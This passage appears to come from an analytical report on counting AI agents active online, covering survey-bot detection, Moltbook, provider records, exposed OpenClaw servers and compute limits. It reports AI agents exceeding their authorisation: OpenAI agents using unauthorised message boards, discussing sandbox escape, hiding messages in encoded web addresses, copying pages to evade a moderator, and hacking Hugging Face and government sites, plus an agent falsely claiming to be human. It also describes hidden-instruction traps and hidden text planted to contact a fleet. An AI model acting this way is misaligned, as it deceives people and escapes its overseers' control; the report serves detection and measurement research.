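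*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, September 2026) argues that cost is a weak barrier. The researchers had nine agent configurations complete a survey 40 times each. Three combined an open-weight model with Nanobrowser, a free browser extension, and ran on a single high-end graphics card. Two used Nanobrowser with a commercial model, and four were commercial products.

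| Configuration | Type | Cost per survey | A check that caught all 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 24B | open | electricity | hidden instruction |
| Ministral 3 14B | open | electricity | hidden instruction |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | open | electricity | hidden instruction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | mixed | $0.04 | hidden instruction |
| GPT-4o | mixed | $0.60 | hidden instruction |
| Browser Use | commercial | $0.048 | reCAPTCHA |
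| Perplexity Comet | commercial | $0.50 | pasting |
| GPT Agent | commercial | $0.50 | pasting |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | commercial | $1.81 | reCAPTCHA |

Most of these configurations cost less to run than the £0.75 people had been paid for the same survey. The open agents were competitive with the commercial ones. They rarely failed reCAPTCHA and never pasted text, but their written answers differed most from people's.

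No single check caught every agent, but the three in the last column would together have caught all 360 runs. This combination may soon stop working, because all five configurations that obeyed the hidden instruction used Nanobrowser. The weakness may lie in how that extension reads a page, and one update could remove it from all five. Pasting is also a poor reason to exclude someone if almost half of human participants do it.

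No agent tested so far has been at once cheap, able to work without human help and reliably undetected. The one that Zhang and colleagues never detected was expensive, and the cheap ones made no special effort to evade the checks. None of the nine had to open an account on a survey platform, pass its identity checks and build up a history, which is the obstacle Rothschild and colleagues emphasise. The experiment is good evidence that running costs no longer explain why agents are rare on survey platforms. If identity checks are the reason instead, the share of agents could rise quickly wherever those checks are weak.

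### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Other platforms lack a register of agents, but Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only that opened in late January 2026, claimed to have 1.5 million registered. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security company Wiz then found the site's database open to anyone and traced the agents to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit how many agents one person could register, so anyone could add any number of them with a short script.

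Two research teams counted the active accounts. Li collected every post from the first two weeks and about 12% of the comments. For *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), Dube, Zhu and colleagues collected posts and comments from the 100 largest communities over 23 days.

| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents that the site claimed | 1.5 million |
| Accounts in Li's data, two weeks | 55,932 |
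| Accounts in Dube and colleagues' data, 23 days | 47,379 |
| Human owners | about 17,000 |
| Active accounts on the busiest day | 12,029 |
| Accounts with at least five posts in two weeks | 9,838 |

Fewer than 4% of the claimed agents appear in Li's data. The data omit some accounts that only commented, but there would have to be a very large number of them to explain the difference. The register counted every agent that had been created, including those that never ran again.

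Even fewer agents were running at any one time. Most used the open-source program OpenClaw, which activates an agent at intervals to check the site. Moltbook's settings put these checks at least four hours apart. If each of the 12,029 accounts active on the busiest day ran six times for one minute each, about 50 would have been running at once, on average.

Activity was also concentrated in a few accounts. In Dube and colleagues' data, the top 1% of accounts, fewer than 500, produced 76% of all posts and comments. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments, 131,399 in total, nearly all of them on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that one operator ran them all.

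The 32% is a share of the comments Li collected. Moltbook received 3.86 million comments in those two weeks, so the four accounts may have written as little as 3.4% of the total, or more if Li's collection missed some of their comments. Either way, the number of comments, like the number of web requests, is a poor guide to the number of agents.

### Posting rhythm as a test of autonomy

Since people could tell their agents what to post, Li tried to separate autonomous from human-directed activity by its timing. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and a person who prompts it at odd moments should disturb the pattern. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

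coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

The coefficient is 0 for an agent that posts exactly every four hours and about 1 for one that posts at completely random times. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this rule, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between.

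The test can easily misclassify an agent that no person is directing. OpenClaw agents decide whether to post each time they wake. If an agent posts with probability p each time, independently of its earlier choices, the gaps between its posts have a coefficient of variation of √(1 − p). With p = 0.2 that is 0.89, which is in the undecided range. The agent would have to post more than three quarters of the times it wakes to count as autonomous.

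A long interruption has a larger effect. Moltbook went offline on 31 January and returned on 3 February. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, although the times given are almost 68 hours apart. If an agent posted every four hours, 15 times before the shutdown and 15 times after, a 68-hour gap would raise its coefficient to about 1.9, well into the human-influenced range, unless the analyst removed the gap first. A 44-hour gap would raise it to about 1.4.

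The test can also mistake an ordinary script for an autonomous agent, because a script on a timer posts at regular intervals. The accounts that Li classed as autonomous made a median of 11.3 posts a day, whereas an agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time would make six. Some of these accounts may therefore have been simple scripts, or agents whose owners had changed the schedule.

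Li had no accounts whose true status was known, and relied on the shutdown for validation. The evidence from the shutdown is contradictory. In one passage, the irregular accounts return first and make up 87.7% of accounts posting in the first six hours. In another, the regular agents resume before their human operators do. The restart had also cancelled every agent's access key, so a person had to reconnect even a fully autonomous agent.

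The 15.3% is therefore better treated as the share of frequent posters with regular timing than as the share of autonomous agents. Li suggests running experiments in which the researchers know which agents a person is prompting. These experiments could provide the method's missing error rates.

### People posing as agents, and agents as people

An account on an agents-only forum declares itself an agent by joining, but on Moltbook this was unreliable because anyone with an agent's access key could post under its name. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. People had good reason to pose as agents, since a post about machine consciousness attracted attention only if a machine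 seemed to have written it.

Agents often claim to be people. In Martherus, Podkul and colleagues' *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys* (2025), OpenAI's Operator agent completed a survey 100 times. It answered "human" every time it was asked whether it was an AI or a human, although no prompt told it to lie. Most of the prompts gave it the age, income and other details of an imaginary respondent, but it gave the same answer when they didn't.

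How a question is asked can change the answer. The agents that attacked Pasquini and colleagues' decoy servers nearly always named their model correctly when the connection procedure asked for it. In Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues' survey, where the prompt told agents to identify as human, they disclosed AI use in only about 20 of 360 runs, and 16 of those came from one model. Where agents are rare, a few people jokingly claiming to be an AI could easily outnumber the agents that admit it. The names that agents gave themselves on public wikis in 2026 are no more reliable unless independently checked.

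People's reports about their own use of AI are also poor evidence. Sehgal and colleagues asked a separate sample of Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help with a study, and 11% said yes. Other workers received a list of statements and reported only how many were true, which hid their answer to the one about AI use. This method gave an estimate of 14%, which was not significantly higher.

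Yet about 63% of the workers in the sample said they used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68% of the weekly users who donated their histories had used it on a study. If those donors were typical of weekly users, at least 43% of all workers had used it on a study, and the self-reports would be too low by a factor of three or more. The gap need not reflect dishonesty, since some workers may have forgotten a single use years earlier.

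## Traces that agents left on public websites in 2026

In 2026, outside researchers discovered rogue agents from text and links that the agents had left on public websites. OpenAI ran most of these agents and had not authorised them to write to the sites. The researchers counted posts, names, links or requests. An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was the only case in which outsiders also saw internal records showing how many agents had taken part.

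### The German wiki

After the Hugging Face attack in July, a group of researchers looked for other agents that might be active online. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they asked the language model Kimi K3 what kinds of website an agent with read-only web access might still be able to write to. Its answer included early wikis, and the group later found thousands of messages on DSEWiki, an almost abandoned German site.

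Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors reported about 18,000 posts by agents, most of them on DSEWiki, in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The agents had given themselves 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents said they were OpenAI's, and OpenAI later confirmed it.

Very few of these posts can be false positives, because people had edited DSEWiki only 20 times in the past decade. At that rate, people would make about 0.2 edits on average in the 40 days from the agents' first post there, on 24 May, to their last, on 2 July. Almost any burst of activity on an abandoned site is suspicious, so such a site can serve as an accidental honeypot.

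The total of 18,000 is less certain. DSEWiki permanently saves only edits of more than 64 characters, so a few deleted pages are lost. Backup copies also inflated the count, because each one added a post without adding an agent. Agents began making these copies, with names starting with ZZZ, after one noticed on 19 June that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order.

Activity was also very uneven. Agents made about 13,000 edits, 72% of the total, in the week from 16 June. They began to message one another openly on 16 June, so part of the jump may have come from more posts per agent. They stopped abruptly on 22 June, except for a return on 1 and 2 July. Collusion.wiki suspects that OpenAI intervened, because addresses linked to the company first visited the wiki on 21 June.

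### Searching from one site to the next

Other people began finding more sites within hours of the report. They used a version of *snowball sampling*, in which sociologists ask each known member of a hidden group to name others. The searchers looked elsewhere for distinctive names, phrases and targets from the wiki, then did the same with names and phrases from each new site they found.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, a Reuters article by Satter and Seetharaman, reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. Many had matched strings of data or usernames from the wiki to posts made elsewhere around the same time. Others looked for activity about the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Some traced activity to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies.

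Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to search. His volunteer Discord group, Swarmchasers, traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but most of the finds were only a handful of posts, and many lacked independent confirmation.

| Who counted | Websites with likely agent activity |
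|---|---|
| Kenneth DeGraff, software developer | at least 10 |
| Swarmchasers | at least 14 |
| Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI | 18 not previously disclosed |
| Von Arx's group | 23 not previously reported |

Von Arx's group reached its total of 23 by 9 September, five days after its first report. This rapid growth reflects the search effort and is little evidence of whether agents were spreading. For example, all 18 of Yoon's sites had activity from between May and July, before that first report.

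The number of sites is also a crude measure of activity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reports close to 30 edits on a chemistry teacher's wiki, more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, and tens of thousands of requests for a single Vanderbilt University address. The chemistry wiki and the German wiki each count as one site, though the German wiki has about 600 times as many posts.

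A match on a long random-looking string is strong evidence, but a match on a search for cancer statistics is weak because many people look them up. Matches from before 4 September are also more reliable, because hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have copied the agents' names before then. Since that date, anyone could have posted a convincing imitation, just as people posed as agents on Moltbook.

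The snowball method also misses agents that share too little with the known ones. Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* describes about 1,000 more messages that the agents had encoded in web addresses. Zenity found them through search engines that index links between websites, and attributes most of them to the same swarm. None of the names in these messages appear in the wiki data, probably because the agents usually made up a new label for each message. A search for known names would therefore have found none of the messages, and a search for known targets would have missed about a third, which concerned subjects absent from the original report, such as the results of a South African cycle race.

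Zenity's search recognises only messages that begin with a particular kind of encoding service, so it would miss any others. The company suspects that the addresses were originally posted on other message boards that nobody has found yet.

OpenAI has confirmed few of the additional sites. When Axios reported on the search, the company had acknowledged only the German wiki. After the Reuters story, the University of Toronto said OpenAI had contacted it about "possible activity" on its link shortener, and the host of six affected wikis received an unsigned email from the company. Satter and Seetharaman do not report that OpenAI confirmed any of the investigators' site counts.

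### Scans of web addresses

urlquery.net is a security service that opens a web address on a user's behalf and records the result. Many of these records are public. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, dating from November 2025 to September 2026. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, published the study.

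Unlike DSEWiki, urlquery.net has many ordinary users, so the researchers graded their evidence as higher or moderate confidence. The stronger evidence starts on 6 March 2026, when a visitor looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried one method after another as each failed. The researchers are less sure of the evidence from November, which consists of bursts of requests for theme park and Thai government data, because a person with a simple script could have made them.

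The study moved the date of the earliest known activity back by at least two months. That date depends on which records people have searched, so it could change again.

Thousands of scans from mid-April onwards used the same technique as the visitor in March. Many had the same targets as the wiki agents, and the scans collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. The shared date is good evidence of a common operator, because unrelated users would be unlikely to stop together. Cable and colleagues also linked the wiki swarm to two attempted hacks of public data providers, one of which targeted an Australian government website. On the day the study came out, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had been involved in intrusions into Australian government sites.

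urlquery.net also recorded a group of agents with a different operator. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *We found a Chinese fleet*, describe agents on Tencent's cloud platform that made more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap, a Chinese map service, between 28 September and 8 October. Most of their questions were mundane, such as which entrance of a zoo people navigate to most. Many of the agents ran in parallel, but the researchers found no evidence that they coordinated, which makes them a fleet and not a swarm.

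The total averages about 240 attempts a day, but as with web requests, the number of agents depends on how many attempts each one made.

The researchers attribute the fleet to Tencent's infrastructure based on technical details of the environment where the agents' code ran. Some of the agents called themselves Claude, the name of Anthropic's models, but the researchers think they were probably mistaken. If so, classifying those agents by the names they gave would have attributed them to the wrong company.

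### Checking searches against internal records

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking skills inside OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work by three investigators on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test. About 1,200 used an unauthorised message board on the company's systems, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

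| What one counts | Number | Per agent on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Storage entries marked as messages | 1.2 million | about 1,000 |
| Distinct messages and files | over 70,000 | about 58 |
| Agents on the board | about 1,200 | 1 |
| Agents in the attack | about 700 | 0.6 |
| Operators | 1 | – |

There are so many entries mainly because agents split files into small pieces. 5,855 files took up 1,048,169 entries, an average of 179 each.

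The investigators also measured how much OpenAI's search for relevant transcripts had missed. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's run, that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether this set was complete, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agents that had written only three of those fifteen.

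OpenAI searched the same transcripts more carefully and found six of the 15 authors. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. A search for suspicious features had missed the rest, even though OpenAI had full access to its own data.

OpenAI then selected transcripts by searching for the message board's own address, which brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators identified the author of 99. Even so, missing agents could have written up to about 5% of all messages. They could make up a larger share of the agents, because agents that rarely wrote are less likely to appear in a random sample of messages.

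Outsiders searching the web can't run this test unless they have a separate record to draw a random sample from. They also can't detect agents that read a page without leaving a trace.

The Hugging Face attack also left public traces, which outsiders found while investigating the wiki swarm. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the team behind the startup Parse learned on 11 September that agents from the wiki swarm had tried to use its product. While searching scanning services for evidence, the team found a dozen links from the Hugging Face attack. Starting from these, it found almost a million links and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code. The links had been public for over two months. Von Arx and her co-authors believe that the two swarms were probably distinct. If so, the snowball method can lead from one group of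 agents to another, at least when they share an operator.

Hugging Face had not known about this list of links, but it confirmed that the code matched its own records. The find was therefore genuine. Hugging Face's record of the attack code was also probably close to complete, since a separate search of this size found no new code.

An analyst could not have worked out the number of attackers from the links alone. If 700 agents made a million links, they averaged about 1,400 each. Someone who guessed ten links per agent would have estimated 100,000 agents.

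### From posts to agents

The 18,000 posts on the German wiki and its sister sites appeared under 3,700 names, an average of 4.9 posts per name. If every name belonged to a different agent, there were 3,700 agents. But if the agents wrote as much as those on the Hugging Face message board, about 58 messages and files each, there were about 310.

The lower figure is probably too low, because many of the Hugging Face agents ran for days, while the wiki agents seem to have had much shorter tasks. The higher figure could be too high, because an agent may use several names, like the one that gave 41 in the experiment by Pasquini and colleagues. It could also be too low, because two agents may choose the same name.

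Agents' names are hard to interpret even with internal records. Two important agents on the Hugging Face board called themselves PHASEONE with different suffixes. METR's investigators first thought the word referred to a stage of a project and did not learn that it was a name until their third visit.

Far fewer agents were running at any moment. The wiki agents usually had five questions to answer. In one example, an agent had about 16 minutes for the first question and then a break of about 44 minutes. If every round followed that schedule, a run would last a little over four hours. If all 3,700 names were separate agents and 72% of them were active in the busiest week, matching that week's share of posts, an average of about 70 would have been running at once.

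| Traces | Search method | Count | Evidence for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki (collusion.wiki) | checked kinds of site that agents might write to | about 18,000 posts | OpenAI's confirmation |
| Encoded addresses (Zenity Labs) | indexes of links between websites | about 1,000 messages | shared targets and style of names |
| urlquery.net (Cable and colleagues) | public scan records | about 30,000 scans | shared targets, tactics and timing, for some |
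| Hugging Face attack (Swarm traces) | followed links from one scan | almost 1 million links | match with Hugging Face's records |
| Tencent-hosted fleet (Eicher and colleagues) | public scan records | over 2,600 attempts | details of the agents' environment |

These counts cannot meaningfully be added, because they use different units and because the wiki posts, encoded addresses and many of the scans probably come from the same swarm. OpenAI's agents account for most of the traces in the table, so the counts are better evidence about a few training and testing runs at one company than about how common rogue agents are elsewhere.

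### Overlap between search teams

Several teams searched for the same agents at about the same time, so capture–recapture could be used to estimate how many sites they all missed. Satter and Seetharaman report that most investigators identified a common core of sites, but they don't report how many sites any two lists shared. If, for example, Yoon's 18 sites and the 23 found by Von Arx's group had 12 in common, the estimated total would be 18 × 23 / 12, or about 35.

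| Sites on both lists (hypothetical) | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 16 | 26 |
| 12 | 35 |
| 8 | 52 |

Even an estimate based on the correct overlap would probably be too low. The teams were hardly independent, because they could all start from the same published wiki data, and some posted their finds on social media, where others could read them. Sites with no connection to the wiki would be missing from both lists and from the estimate. Von Arx told Reuters that "we have no idea how much is out there."

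Using names instead of sites would give an absurdly high estimate, because the agents kept inventing new names. The wiki data contain 3,700 names and Zenity's messages perhaps 1,000, with no overlap. A common variant of the formula, which adds one to each number to avoid dividing by zero, gives an estimate of 3.7 million names.

It would be better to count the agents' questions, since agents on different sites looked up the same obscure facts. One team could list the questions in wiki histories, and another could list those in scan records without seeing the first list. The existing data would need care, because Cable and colleagues linked scans to the wiki swarm by their shared targets. Comparing the lists would give an estimate of how many questions left public traces. Only OpenAI could say how many agents had worked on each question.

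### The fleet that read about itself

Eicher and colleagues published a preliminary report on the Tencent-hosted fleet on 4 October, while the fleet was still running. They later noticed a message in one of the online drop boxes where the agents stored results. The message seemed to show that agents had read the report.

The researchers then added text to the report, invisible to human readers, that offered agents a service for retrieving data from the web. The researchers ran this service with the help of a Claude agent. Several agents replied. One described itself as an automated research agent and said it was running in a restricted Tencent environment, but it declined to give technical details for security reasons. As far as the researchers know, nobody outside the operator had communicated with a running fleet of rogue agents before.

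The exchange produced information missing from public logs, but it also affected how the fleet later behaved. Agents that used the new service may have made fewer attempts of their own, while agents that read about other agents' methods may have made more. If some had stopped using urlquery.net after learning that researchers were watching it, the count would have fallen even though just as many agents were running.

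Only the six days before 4 October are free of this influence. To track a fleet over time, researchers would have to finish a baseline count before publishing anything or contacting the agents, though they may have good reasons to warn people sooner. They can also try to keep agents from reading the report. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* observed that collusion.wiki rejects requests from Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers. Blocking those servers would not stop an agent that ran elsewhere or read a copy.

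### Finds from November and December

Two more recent reports came from organisations that agents had targeted. Epoch AI's November incident report, mentioned earlier, described agents probing its website. In December, Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for credentials to Amazon's cloud service, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). Related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies. The number of targets does not show how many agents were involved, since one agent could have attacked all three companies or a swarm could have attacked each.

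A company attacked by agents can detect them even if they leave no public text, but it sees only what reaches its own systems. Outsiders learn of the attack only if someone reports it.

Much of the OpenAI swarm's activity was publicly visible, but Fetterman goes too far in calling it "fully traceable through public records", because some wiki pages are lost and scans can be private. He argues convincingly that so much was visible because the agents had nowhere private to store and share their work, so they used public services. Attackers' agents mostly have their own infrastructure, but Fetterman expects them to share some habits, including labelling their own work and working in bursts separated by pauses. A company that found such labels in its logs could publish them for others to search for, although attackers could read the list too.

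## Provider records, exposed servers and computing capacity

Even an agent that never posts in public needs a computer and a language model to run. Companies that supply models keep usage records. Scanners can find some of the servers that agents run on, and the world's stock of AI chips limits how many agents can run at once.

### What model providers can count

A provider can count the accounts that use its models, the sessions in its own products, and the requests and tool calls that reach its servers. Of these counts, accounts are closest to the number of operators, and sessions are closest to the number of agent instances. But Anthropic found that requests from customers' own software are hard to group into sessions.

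Usage figures often count *tokens*, the fragments of words that models read and write. In *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, Downing (2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, attributed 7.3 trillion tokens to agents and 1.4 trillion to humans. Agents mostly reread text they have already processed, so the ratio of tokens is not the ratio of agents to people. If each agent run made 50 requests of 100,000 tokens, it would use 5 million tokens, and 7.3 trillion tokens would cover about 1.5 million runs. If each run made five requests of 10,000 tokens, the same total would cover 146 million runs.

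Spending is an equally ambiguous measure of the number of agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. The researchers may have started more agents, run each one for longer or switched to more expensive models.

### Disclosed attacks and misbehaviour

Providers also publish cases in which agents did harm. In September 2025, Anthropic detected GTG-1002, a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, agents carried out 80% to 90% of the operation. Neither figure shows how many instances the group ran, which could have been thirty or several hundred.

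OpenAI's disclosures about its own agents have the same problem, because one case can involve any number of agents. The Hugging Face attack, for example, was one case involving about 700 agents. OpenAI also made some of the disclosures after outsiders had discovered the cases, as with the German wiki.

The number of published cases depends on more than the number of actual ones:

published cases = actual cases × chance that the provider notices × chance that it publishes

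If a provider notices half of the cases of agent misbehavior and publishes half of those, the true number is four times the published one. Published cases could double because agents misbehaved more, because monitoring improved or because the provider published a larger share of the cases it noticed.

Some attackers divide their work among several AI providers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an intrusion into Mexican government and water utility systems that combined OpenAI's models with Claude. Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 security devices in at least 55 countries, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Each provider sees only part of such an attack and may not recognise it. If all of them recognise and report it, adding up their reports counts one attacker several times.

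Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a standard format for alerts and an international exchange where model providers and cloud companies would share signs of malicious agents. The exchange could remove some duplicates if members recorded enough detail to match their cases, but it would not cover the far larger number of harmless agents.

A count based on provider records would miss agents that attackers run with open-weight models on their own hardware. The distribution of computing power gives a very rough idea of how many such agents could be running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's AI total at the end of 2025. But much of the rest does other work, such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media users, so only some of it can be running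 open-weight agents.

### Agents whose model stays in place

An agent can act on websites around the world while its model stays in one data centre. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the open internet, but their model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a neural network, never left OpenAI's machines. As the newsletter Hyperdimensional points out, someone could eventually have found those machines and shut them down.

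This also makes such agents countable. They can't choose a next step unless the model produces text, and that happens on hardware the developer controls. The developer could therefore list every running instance, including any that had exceeded its instructions. Staff would still have to examine what each agent did to identify those, and OpenAI's searches after the Hugging Face attack show how easily they can miss some.

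A self-sustaining agent would not appear on any such list if it ran a copy of its model elsewhere. Hyperdimensional expects groups of these agents to spread across dozens of cloud companies and perhaps combine models from different developers, so no single company could count them. Their running costs would still limit their number. Hyperdimensional suspects that competition among agents would push pay for online gig work down to subsistence level, leaving them no profit to fund new copies unless they found better-paid work, such as crime.

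### Scans for OpenClaw

Scanning companies can find agent software on servers that accept connections from the whole internet. In 2026 they mainly studied OpenClaw, the open-source agent that most Moltbook accounts used. People usually install it on their own computers, but some leave its control panel, a web page on port 18789, open to anyone.

Censys, a company that scans all public IPv4 addresses, searched for panels whose titles contained either of the program's two earlier names. According to its *OpenClaw in the Wild*, it found 21,639 on 31 January, up from around 1,000 less than a week before. Other totals from the first months of 2026 go as high as 500,000.

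Timing explains part of the range. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, first found 24,034 instances and had found more than 40,000 by the time it finished its report, according to Techzine. The count also depends on the unit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the later total as 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses, so counting addresses would have given a result 29% lower.

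Some totals may include servers that are no longer running. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, from AI Insight Log, describes a public list of 250,586 entries that gives an activity state for each. If the list keeps instances that have gone offline, its total covers past as well as current instances, and a scan on a single day would come closer to the number running.

Tools differ even more in how they recognize the software. Some count a server only if it names the software in its reply, while others also use technical details such as encryption certificates. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that the two methods can produce counts that differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day.

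Differences in method probably also explain the largest gap. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites live checks from late March that found at least about 500,000 instances, eight times as many as Censys found on 31 March. Ordinary growth or decline could hardly produce such a large difference within a few days.

| Who counted | When | Exposed instances |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January 2026 | 21,639 |
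| SecurityScorecard (Infosecurity Magazine) | early 2026 | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard (CyberDesserts) | February 2026 | 135,000 |
| Live checks (*ASTELD*) | late March 2026 | about 500,000 or more |
| Censys (CyberDesserts) | 31 March 2026 | 63,070 |
| Public list (AI Insight Log) | undated | 250,586 |

CyberDesserts compares SecurityScorecard's 135,000 with Censys' 63,070 and concludes that exposure fell by 53% in about six weeks. The comparison is weak evidence of a fall because the figures come from different companies. Censys' own count nearly tripled between January and March, although the two searches identified the software differently and Censys may have recorded a higher peak in between.

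The number of exposed instances can fall without any agent stopping. CyberDesserts notes that when an operator closes the port, the instance disappears from the scan but OpenClaw keeps running. Other operators use tunnels, which provide remote access without opening a port to the internet, and Censys knows of no reliable figure for how many do. In January, at least 30% of the instances Censys found were on Alibaba's cloud, but it warns that this may partly reflect which installations are visible.

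### Exposed software and working agents

Most exposed AI software is not agent software. Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI software in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*). The total includes databases and servers that only host models. The most common product, with 113,926 servers, was n8n, which connects programs such as Slack and Google Drive to AI models. An n8n workflow can let a model choose its steps, but it can also follow a fixed sequence like an ordinary script. OpenClaw came second, with just over 54,000 control panels, according to ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026).

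An exposed panel also doesn't show that an agent is working. If each of the 63,070 instances from March worked for two hours a day, about 5,300 would be working at any moment. Some owners may not know they have an instance. Krebs on Security describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

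Scans can also find software made for attacks. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) announced daily scans for 15 programs that let language models look for weaknesses in other systems and exploit them with little human help. Abdullahi's *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (2026) reports that the nonprofit found about 4,200 exposed instances.

That is 1,400 times as many as the three agents confirmed by Palisade's decoys, but some installations may never have been used in an attack, and some probably belong to professional security testers. A scan would also miss careful attackers, who would keep their control panels off the public internet. A daily scan with a fixed method could still show whether the use of these tools is growing, which a series of figures from different companies cannot show.

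### A ceiling from computing power

Since every agent needs a model to produce text, the world's chips set a limit:

maximum simultaneous agents = total output per second / output per agent per second

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much total output Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, would produce if it ran on all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025. These 3.4 million chips provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

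Serving a model takes two steps. The chips first process the whole input at once, which is limited by how fast they can calculate. They then produce the output one token at a time, which is limited by how fast they can move data in and out of memory. Because chips can do one step for some users while doing the other for different users, total output is determined by whichever is slower, calculation or data movement.

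Epoch AI adjusted this calculation to match 111 benchmark runs, which lowered the estimate for a rack of 72 GB200 chips from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. That rate assumes 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. Longer inputs require more computation and memory traffic, so total output falls.

The table divides Epoch AI's totals by three possible agent speeds. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users would accept. Li and Bye assume that 20% of computing power serves paying customers, an assumption they call conservative.

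| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Total output (tokens per second) | 35 per agent, all capacity | 35 per agent, 20% of capacity | 10 per agent, all capacity | 100 per agent, 20% of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 571 million | 114 million | 2 billion | 40 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 171 million | 34 million | 600 million | 12 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 3 million | 50 million | 1 million |

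The results range from one million to two billion, although every column uses the same chips and model. Average speed matters because an agent that spends most of its time waiting for web pages or other programs needs little computing power. The same hardware supports 3.5 times as many agents at an average of 10 tokens a second as at 35.

The middle row probably fits coding agents best, because their requests average around 25,000 tokens of input. Some sessions get much longer, but the bottom row is probably too low for them, because Epoch AI treats each request as new. Agents can reuse stored results for text the model has already processed. *AA-AgentPerf*, a hardware benchmark from Artificial Analysis, replays real coding sessions that grow beyond 100,000 tokens, and the chips fully process only the new text at each turn.

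An analyst can also use the benchmark to calculate a ceiling more directly, without guessing an average speed. It measures how many agents a system can support at once per megawatt of power, accounting for pauses and reused text. If a system supported 1,000 agents per megawatt, for example, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 could have supported at most 1.9 million agents at once.

The ceiling is rising quickly. Epoch AI expects output for a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year, and Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates even faster recent growth in the capacity to run agents. At those rates, the 171 million in the middle row would grow to between 580 and 790 million by the end of 2026. Including the other 60% of the world's AI computing power would raise the ceiling further.

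Actual use is much lower. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process around 5 billion input and output tokens a second. If there are 25 input tokens for each output token, that is about 190 million output tokens a second, enough for 5.5 million simultaneous sessions at 35 output tokens a second each. These sessions include people chatting with a model as well as agents. Epoch AI published its article in May, and token use has been growing about tenfold a year, so the figure could be several times higher by December.

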